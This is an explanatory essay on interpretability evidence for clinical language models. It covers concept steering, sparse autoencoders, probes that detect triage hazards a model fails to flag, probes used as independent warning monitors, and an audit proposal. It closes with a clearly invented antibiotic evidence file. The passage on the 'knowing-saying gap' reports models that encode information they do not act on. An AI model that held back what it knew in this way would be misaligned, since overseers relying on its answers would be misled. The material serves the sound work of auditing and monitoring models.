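Steerling is a concept bottleneck language model, meaning its developer trained it to send its predictions through named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 concepts that the developer labelled, about 100,000 that the model learned on its own, and a remainder for everything else. The concepts contribute to each word's score by addition. If "drug interaction" is active at 0.5 and each unit adds 4 to the score for "urgent", it contributes 2 points, and setting the concept to zero removes them.

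That looks like a causal account built into the model. The developer reports that over 84% of the contribution to each prediction comes through the concepts. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, also from Guide Labs, Nguyen (2026) strengthened 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. The average score for how well the text expressed the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its quality.

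In the triage experiment, switching off the concepts most associated with hazards should have made Steerling miss more of them, but it instead caught 17 that it had previously missed. Switching off random concepts had much the same effect, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two. Suppose a screen listed "obstetric emergency" as a reason for a warning. If that concept had helped cause the warning, changing it should affect the warning more than changing unrelated concepts does. If it doesn't, the list only shows which concepts were active, and a doctor would be wrong to read it as the reason for the recommendation.

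Steerling may base its triage decisions on the concepts it learned on its own or on the remainder, and the researchers changed neither. Its answers may also have been too unstable for any concept to show an effect. Steerling caught 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or 36%. If it had drawn each answer again with a 36% chance of a catch, it would have corrected about 30 of the 85 misses and lost about 30 of the 47 catches. With random concepts changed, it corrected 26 misses and lost 29 catches. Running the unchanged model twice would have shown how much of this was chance.

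Steerling was also a poor choice for the task. Nguyen notes that it is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. On real patient messages, it flagged 4 of 12 hazards and 62 of 188 benign messages, about a third of each. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that these concepts explain Steerling's triage answers, but it can't show whether concepts would explain the answers of a model that was competent at triage.

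### The sparse autoencoder that changed nothing

No ready-made SAE existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the researchers trained one on 62,662 token activations from the same 400 cases. It had 16,384 features, or fewer than four training activations per feature. On average, about 1,455 features were active per token, compared with 64 in the SAE that Mu and Chen used on discharge notes. Nearly a quarter of the features (3,695) differed significantly between hazard and benign cases, so calling a feature "hazard-associated" meant little.

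SAEs already had a weak record at steering language models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had found that simple baselines did better. Still, a result of exactly zero is strange. Basu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's later layers compensated for the change, but a random push at a later layer altered 14 answers.

Another possibility is that the change never reached the model. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, warn that with one common way of loading a model, the code for such interventions can run without an error but alter nothing. There is no evidence that this happened here, but the researchers could rule it out by showing that the activations in the next layer had changed.

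### How much the probe knew

Of the 400 cases, one physician on the team wrote 200, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those were hazards. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising where a case came from. If it called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign, it would catch 132 of the 144 hazards and clear 188 of the 256 benign cases. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two rates:

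$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{132}{144} + \tfrac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The two sources are probably easy to tell apart. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found colloquial language in 59% of real Medicaid messages and 20% of scenarios written by physicians.

The probe must have learned more than each case's source, because it classified about 385 of the 400 cases correctly and the source alone would give 320. But the triage paper reports the probe's results only for all the cases together, and these are weak evidence of how well it did on real messages. Of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case, only 12 × 188 = 2,256 consist of two real messages. The probe could have ranked 30% of those wrongly and still scored 0.982 if it ranked every other pair correctly.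 The roughly 15 cases it misclassified could have included all 12 real hazards.

A probe at the first layer already had an AUROC of 0.964. The model has done little processing of the text by that point, so the probe must rely largely on which words the text contains. Those words are fair evidence of a hazard, but describing the probe's result as knowledge that Qwen failed to act on would overstate it.

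*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses better controls, testing probes on whole groups of problems and whole types of error that were excluded from training. The triage researchers could have trained a probe on the physician-written cases and tested it on the real messages, or excluded all obstetric emergencies from training and then tested the probe on them.

The headline gap of 53 percentage points also mixes two different measures, since it is the probe's AUROC minus the share of hazards Qwen caught. Qwen caught 45% of hazards and cleared 84% of benign cases, so its answers have an AUROC of about 0.65, and the gap on that scale is 33 points. The probe had another advantage because it was trained on hundreds of cases labeled by the physicians, while Qwen had to infer from a short prompt what they would count as a hazard.

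### What counted as a miss

A program scored the models' answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor" or "emergency room". If Qwen advised a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, the program could count that as a miss. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's share of hazards caught rose from 45% to 73%. So in about 40 of the 79 misses that the researchers were trying to correct, Qwen seems to have caught the hazard but used wording that wasn't on the original list. Another 21 of the physician-written hazards concerned privacy, where good advice might mention neither a doctor nor an emergency.

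The scoring could still bias the comparison between steered and unsteered answers, although Basu and colleagues argue that it doesn't because it treats both alike. They built the push from the difference between "caught" and "missed" cases, which partly reflects phrasing, so the push could "correct" a miss by changing "the patient's provider" to "your doctor". Physicians could settle the question by reading the answers without knowing which were steered, which wouldn't take long for 144 hazards.

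### Results from other models

No exact replication seems to exist. The closest thing to a reply is *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), which tested two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B on 60 triage cases. Each model answered every case both in free text and by choosing a letter. A probe trained on activations from the patient's description identified emergencies with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in either format. At the position where the model chooses a letter, the AUROC fell to 0.87 and 0.84 in the Gemma models and to 0.53, roughly chance, in Qwen3-8B.

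This may explain the earlier results. Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over the whole input, so their probe could use information that never reached the position where the answer begins. The image models that counted objects behaved similarly.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also removed and steered features in the smaller Gemma model, which changed at most 2 of 60 answers. They used published SAEs, so a badly trained SAE isn't the only possible reason for such failures. However, they targeted features related to the answer format, not to hazards. They describe their medical features as readouts and warn against treating them as causal controls or clinical monitors.

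Outside medicine, steering has often failed too. Roy and colleagues steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along directions that separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions, but corrected no answers at any of the six strengths they tried. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blended activations from a correct attempt at a problem into a failed attempt, which reduced one small model's accuracy to zero.

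Evidence on larger models is thinner. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds that the activations of Llama-3.1-70B contain information about whether it needs a tool, such as a calculator, and about whether it will call one. The two signals lie in almost unrelated directions. So the gap between knowing and doing isn't confined to small models, although this study didn't involve triage or test a correction.

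*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measures a similar gap in what large models write about cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. This gap is much smaller than 53 points, but a model may have relevant information in its activations that it never writes down.

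Large models can miss hazards. In the later Medicaid study, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 30% of the hazards in 2,000 real messages, GPT-5.5 caught 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2%. Their developers have since released newer models. Outside researchers can't probe the activations of any of the three to learn whether they encoded the hazards the model missed.

### Describing a model, detecting its errors and correcting them

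A developer might claim that internal evidence describes what a model computed, shows when the model is wrong, or can be used to correct the error, and each claim needs separate support.

The probe of Qwen describes the model only in a weak sense, because it doesn't show that Qwen's answers depend on the information the probe found. But failing to correct errors doesn't refute a causal account. Suppressing Haiku's preeclampsia features gave good evidence that they influenced its answer, and showing this didn't require correcting a wrong answer. The random controls are a more serious problem for that account, because they test whether a named concept matters more than an arbitrary one.

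Basu and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that they do. That is reasonable when a developer presents such a tool as a safeguard, but too much to ask of a developer who claims only to report which factors influenced a recommendation. Neither Criterion 4 nor the EU's rules on interpretation require the explanation to be a way to correct errors.

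Correction is also the claim that regulators can most easily judge without understanding the model's internals. If a developer steers or retrains a model and it then catches more hazards on new cases without many more false alarms, the validation results are enough to support the claim. The paper suggests next trying retraining or changing several layers at once.

The evidence is stronger for detecting errors than for correcting them, although detection may not require access to the model's internals. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed the same Qwen model for whether proposed answers to US medical exam questions were correct, with an AUROC of 0.795. Asking Qwen whether the answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes" worked about as well. On Roy and colleagues'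 trivia questions, the model's confidence in its own words detected errors better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.671. The probe's main advantage was that it worked before the model had written anything.

### A probe as an independent warning

Since steering mostly failed, Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model's answer alone and using a probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This avoids the hardest problem, which is getting the model to use the information in its answer. The monitor's value depends on how many false alarms it raises for each real hazard it flags.

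In the later Medicaid study, physicians found hazards in 165 of 2,000 messages, or 8.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the hazard in 116 of these and correctly cleared 1,598 benign messages. Suppose Anthropic ran a probe on the messages that the model cleared, and the probe flagged 90% of the missed hazards and 10% of the benign messages. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 could achieve these rates. The table compares this probe's results with its results at a hazard rate of 1%, and with those of a text classifier from the study, which at one setting flagged 41% of hazards and 24% of benign messages.

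| Second check on 2,000 messages | Missed hazards flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good probe, 8.2% hazards | 104 of 116 | 160 | 39% |
| Good probe, 1% hazards | 13 of 14 | 172 | 7% |
| Text classifier, 8.2% hazards | 48 of 116 | 385 | 11% |

With the good probe, a clinician who read 264 extra messages would find 104 hazards, which seems well worth the time. At a hazard rate of 1%, the same probe would give about 13 false alarms for every hazard, and busy staff might start to ignore it. All three rows assume that the second check does as well on the hazards the model missed as on the rest. This is optimistic because the model and the check may struggle with the same vague messages.

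The text classifier's row may be closer to what a developer should expect at first. On the real messages, the study's trained classifiers had AUROCs of only about 0.56 to 0.61. To catch 86% of hazards, the study's screening tool had to flag 729 of every 1,000 messages. Clinicians reading 855 of them at random would catch the same share on average, so the tool spared them about 126 messages per 1,000. A probe on a large model's activations might do much better, but the pooled 0.982 is weak evidence that it would.

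A developer would also have to choose the score that triggers the alarm and keep checking it. Mishra and colleagues found that their Qwen probe's AUROC fell by 0.23 on questions from Indian medical exams. Changes in writing style lowered AUROC by an average of 0.13, and all four models did worst on the shorthand of clinical notes. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A cutoff that works on tidy test cases could therefore flag almost all or almost none of the notes in a real clinic.

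The person who receives the warning may still accept the model's wrong answer, as clinicians did in the experiments with explanations. An emergency monitor would still count as a medical device in the United States, because FDA's exemption doesn't cover time-critical decisions, so FDA could ask for the count of hazards and false alarms on real messages before the monitor went on sale.

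## A proposal for auditable interpretability, applied to an antibiotic recommendation

The triage experiment shows how much a finding about a model's internals can depend on the scoring, the controls and the choice of test cases. An auditor would have to check all three before relying on the finding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have no agreed way to do that. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a proposal from June 2026, calls on them to develop one.

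The proposal opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The proposal also warns about hand-picked examples, explanations that fail on new data, and automatic labelling, which can produce sensible names for features of an untrained network with random weights.

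In an appendix, the proposal works through an imaginary audit. A model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether the case is urgent because of a possible heart attack. Researchers replace the key symptoms, so the model stops answering "urgent". They then copy activations from the original run into the altered one, one component at a time, and conclude that the components that bring back "urgent" do the reasoning. The auditors repeat the experiment with new random seeds and get similar results. But the study measured only the probability of "urgent", so the auditors recalculate with the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

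$$\Delta \ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent})$$

Several components that looked important turn out to have little effect on this difference, or a negative one, and the auditors reject the conclusion.

For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 40% and all other words 40%. After the researchers copy in an activation, the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely, so $\Delta \ell$ stays at about −0.69.

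### What the proposal asks for

Under the proposal, researchers would review each other's work continuously on a shared platform. They would post replications, criticisms and negative results, which are now scattered across forums and private messages. Practices that proved useful would become guidelines for auditors. Software would also record which evidence each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false.

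For circuits, the proposal suggests testing whether the circuit alone preserves the model's behaviour, whether changes outside it leave the behaviour intact, whether every part is necessary, and whether the explanation still holds on different data. It also suggests trying each method first on networks whose circuits researchers already know. The InterpBench benchmark contains 86 such networks.

The proposal doesn't set pass marks because it is meant to start a process for writing guidelines, so a developer can't yet comply with it.

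According to the proposal, the law requires certain outcomes but leaves the method open, and the most specific requirement it cites comes from outside medicine. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that if they deny credit because of someone's spending, they must identify the specific behaviour responsible. This requires lenders to explain which inputs caused the denial, but not to provide evidence from inside the model. The proposal makes a good case that internal evidence needs auditing if anyone relies on it, but a weaker case that regulators need such evidence.

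The proposal answers the objection that if a method for steering a model works, nobody needs to audit the theory behind it. The reply is that someone still has to define "works" and test the method under realistic conditions. A clinical study already does both for a medical device. Auditing matters more when a developer tells doctors why the model made a recommendation, because a clinical study doesn't test that claim.

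Another objection is that the field is too young and changes too fast for standards. The proposal answers that basic techniques will last and that guidelines can stay short and open to revision. Revisable guidelines suit researchers better than manufacturers, who need to know which version they must meet. The proposal acknowledges that the platform has no users yet and that exhaustive tests may be too expensive for the largest models.

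### Other standards of evidence

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that rerun studies rather than just read their descriptions, and tested them on 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often something as mundane as a missing software package. Other AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, so the figure may not apply to published research by people.

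The reviewing agents found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that the experts had missed. Their agreement with the experts was above 80%, but it fell to about 45% when the agents couldn't run the code. The checklist tool demonstrated in the auditability proposal may have a similar weakness, because its language model only reads a written explanation and marks which kinds of evidence it contains.

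Rerunning the code also can't show whether another competent analyst would have chosen different settings and reached a different conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to predict who received something. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement an EU technical file might contain.

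The most common statement, at 41%, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, placed it in the late layers. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about the circuit's size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contained some real information, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

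Mahale proposes that developers declare every defensible combination of settings and file a claim only if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the most common answer and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, nine analyses in ten must agree. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are best, which is a real advantage. But a developer could pass by declaring only settings that happen to agree, and requiring a citation for each one, as Mahale does, would only partly prevent that. The evidence also comes from one small model and one task.

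Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a proposal that would take less work. Authors would say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section listing such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they couldn't have seen such a section.

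*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) sets a harder test. Quirke, a co-author of the auditability proposal, studied a component that Qwen 2.5 7B uses to add and subtract times. Removing a small group that included this component damaged the answers, and restoring the component's activation repaired 82% of the damage it had caused. Quirke then copied the activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the score of the addition answer by 1.21, which would have looked like a success without a control. But copying the activation from another subtraction question raised that score by 1.34, so the component was carrying general context and not the instruction to add.

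### An evidence file for an antibiotic program

FDA's 2026 guidance describes software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospitalisations and previous antibiotic exposure. FDA normally treats a single recommendation as failing Criterion 3, which covers software that offers options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The developer must still let the doctor review the basis for the recommendation. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA would regulate it as a device.

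The program, patients and test results in this example are invented. A language model reads the admission notes of adults with pneumonia and recommends either the antibiotic ceftriaxone, a standard choice, or cefepime, which also works against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that resists many drugs.

According to *Factors Associated with Anti-Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Anti-Pseudomonas aeruginosa Therapy* (Trujillo, Diep and colleagues, 2025), the US guideline recommends treating for *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium grew in the patient's respiratory cultures within the past year, or if the pneumonia is severe and the patient had both a hospital stay and injected antibiotics in the preceding 90 days. The patient in this exercise has severe pneumonia and left hospital six weeks ago after a course of intravenous antibiotics. The program recommends cefepime.

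FDA might consider severe pneumonia too urgent for Criterion 4, but the exercise assumes that the doctor has enough time.

Before running any experiments, the developer writes down a precise claim: when version 1.0 recommends cefepime for a patient who received injected antibiotics during a hospital stay in the last 90 days, that history is usually the reason. "Usually" means that suppressing the history inside the model changes the recommendation for at least 60% of such patients, while suppressing random features changes it for no more than 10%.

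Next, the developer identifies the features and the circuit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one feature for recent hospital stays and another for recent injected antibiotics. In attribution graphs for several patients, both activate a group of features for resistant infections, and this group raises the score for cefepime. Two doctors check the hospital feature against 400 notes. It is active on 188 of the 200 notes that mention a recent stay, and on 14 of the 200 that don't. According to the auditability proposal, a feature can miss cases because a narrower feature takes over, so the doctors also read the 12 missed notes. Most of these notes describe transfers from nursing homes, and the developer adds the feature for those transfers.

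The developer then intervenes on the program's features, using 200 patients with this history for whom the program recommends cefepime. Suppressing the history features changes the recommendation to ceftriaxone for 148 patients (74%). Suppressing random features of similar strength changes it for an average of 12 (6%).

The developer also uses Quirke's test. In 100 pairs of similar patients, it copies the history features' activations from a patient with a recent stay into the run for a patient without one. This changes 61 recommendations to cefepime. Copying the activations from patients who had no recent stay but got a cefepime recommendation for another reason changes only 8. If this second copy had also changed about 60, the features might have represented a general preference for cefepime rather than the patient's history.

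The claim also has to hold for new patients and new wording. At a hospital whose records the developer has never used, suppressing the features changes 102 of 150 recommendations (68%). When nurses rewrite 100 records in ward shorthand, suppressing the features changes 66 of the recommendations. The developer also moves the date of the hospital stay three years into the past in the original 200 records. Only a recent stay should affect the recommendation, and after this edit 142 recommendations (71%) change to ceftriaxone.

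To estimate how much remains unexplained, the developer compares the scores for the two drugs. Cefepime leads by 2.0 on average among the 200 patients, and trails by 1.0 among similar patients without the history. Suppressing the features takes the average from 2.0 to −0.4, so the features account for

$$\frac{2.0 - (-0.4)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = 80\%$$

of the difference. The other 20% is unexplained, and 52 of the 200 patients would still get cefepime without these features.

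These results support a claim about what influenced the recommendation. It would be much harder to show that something else, such as the patient's insurance, had no influence, because the model might represent it in places the developer never examined. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a similar problem, proving that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, as largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

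Finally, following Mahale, the developer repeats the analysis with 40 defensible combinations of settings. The patient's history is the main factor in 37 of them, or 92.5%, so the result passes at a tolerance of 10% but would fail at 5%.

### An update that sinks the claim

The language model's supplier then releases version 1.1, and the developer can't assume that the old features still exist. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) found that for 55% of the known features in their test, whether an SAE recovered the feature depended on the SAE's random starting point. They also couldn't use their mathematical guarantees to confirm that features survived between two saved stages of the same training run. The tests were small and artificial, so the figure for a real model could be quite different, but the results are a good reason to find and test the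 features again.

| Test (invented results) | Pass mark | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress history features | At least 60% change | 148 of 200 (74%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Suppress random features | At most 10% change | 12 of 200 (6%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Suppress history features, new hospital | At least 60% change | 102 of 150 (68%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| Suppress history features, shorthand records | At least 60% change | 66 of 100 (66%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
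| Move the stay three years back | At least 50% change | 142 of 200 (71%) | 38 of 200 (19%) |
| Analyses that agree on the main factor | At least 90% | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

Version 1.1 does about as well as version 1.0 on every test except the one with the changed date, and failing that test is enough to refute the claim. The new version recommends cefepime after almost any hospital stay with injected antibiotics, including one from three years ago, although the guideline's limit is 90 days. The features still affect the recommendation, but "recent" is now the wrong label for them. The developer must fix the program or stop telling doctors that a recent stay was the reason.

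An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If only 15 of 1,000 test patients had an old stay and no recent one, getting all 15 wrong would lower accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points. The test that caught it was also one of the easiest in the file to run, because changing a date requires no access to the model's internals.

### What the doctor would see

For version 1.0, the screen might read:

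- Consider cefepime instead of ceftriaxone.
- Main factor: a hospital stay with intravenous antibiotics that ended six weeks ago. Without this history, the program would suggest ceftriaxone.
- The pneumonia guideline recommends treating for *Pseudomonas* when pneumonia is severe and the patient had a hospital stay and injected antibiotics in the last 90 days. This patient's record meets these conditions.
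- The program did not check earlier cultures. Please review them.

The second item is the causal account, and the third gives the clinical grounds, with a link to the guideline. The screen would also need a link to the program's validation results.

The causal sentence would be wrong for many of the 52 patients who would get cefepime anyway. The program should rerun each patient's note with the history deleted and display the sentence only if the recommendation changes. This check is enough to produce the sentence, but the internal tests make it more reliable because they can detect when the model is still using the same hospital stay from another part of the note.

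The last item points to a larger problem. FDA's description of this function doesn't list earlier cultures among its inputs, but a positive culture is one of the guideline's two reasons for treating *Pseudomonas*. FDA also says the inputs shouldn't omit material information. Adding the cultures would help patients more than explaining a recommendation made without them.

### What stays in the auditor's file

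The doctor doesn't need the feature numbers or the results for random features. The file for an auditor or regulator would contain those, along with the exact versions of the model and the SAE, the labelled notes, the code, the three analyses that disagreed and the failed test of version 1.1. With the code and the models, the auditor could rerun the experiments instead of relying on a description. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to review each project.

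The file would also list the assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for. One is that suppressing the features removes all of the model's information about the hospital stay. If some remains, the stay may matter more than the 74% suggests. Another is that suppression doesn't disturb the model in other ways. If it does, the stay may matter less, although the results for random features make a large disturbance unlikely.

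If the program is exempt, FDA will not routinely see the file. A hospital could ask for it before buying the program, or pay an outside auditor to read it. If FDA regulated the program as a device, the developer could include the file in its submission.

### Simpler routes to the same recommendation

A programmer could write the guideline's two conditions as a fixed rule in a few lines of code. An accurate description of the rule would also give the clinical grounds for the recommendation, as in FDA's kidney-failure example. If the facts are only in free text, a language model could extract them for the rule to use, much as in UpDoc's insulin device.

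Matching the patient to a cited guideline passage works equally well, as long as the match determines the recommendation, which it didn't in the home dialysis example.

The fixed rule is crude. *Identify Drug-Resistant Pathogens in Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* notes that most individual risk factors are only weakly associated with drug-resistant bacteria, and that no validated score identifies the right patients reliably enough. Hospitals can partly compensate by finding out which factors matter locally. *Investigating risk factors for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes how to do this with electronic records from five hospitals.

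A more sophisticated alternative, tested in the INSPIRE trials, already has better evidence than most AI tools. It shows doctors a prompt when they order an extended-spectrum antibiotic, one that works against more resistant bacteria. The software estimates the patient's risk of a resistant infection with classification trees, which use more than 60 variables and data from 927,008 patients (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*). If the risk is below 10%, the prompt recommends a standard antibiotic, and the doctor can override the recommendation for any reason.

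Suppose a decision tree places this patient in a group with 2,000 past patients, 60 of whom had a resistant infection. The program reports a risk of 3%. That number comes directly from the computation, and a doctor can understand it and ask whether this patient resembles the other 2,000.

The researchers ran four trials that randomly assigned whole hospitals to the prompts or to routine practice, two with 59 hospitals and two with 92. Among the 36,861 patients with cancer, the prompts reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of infection. Gohil and colleagues found no evidence of more intensive care transfers or longer stays. The hospitals with prompts also gave doctors education and feedback, so the prompts may not account for the whole reduction.

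The evidence file for the language model would take much more work than a fixed rule and show less about patients than these trials do. If the two doctors each spent two minutes per note, labelling the 400 notes would take them about 27 hours in total. Testing 100 random sets of features on 200 patients would take 20,000 runs of the model. The developer would also have to train an SAE and repeat much of the work after every update. A fixed rule needs a new review only when the guideline or the code changes.

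The file might be worth producing if the language model chose antibiotics clearly better than rules or trees could, perhaps by using details in the notes that those methods can't process. But the developer would first need to show this in a trial like INSPIRE.
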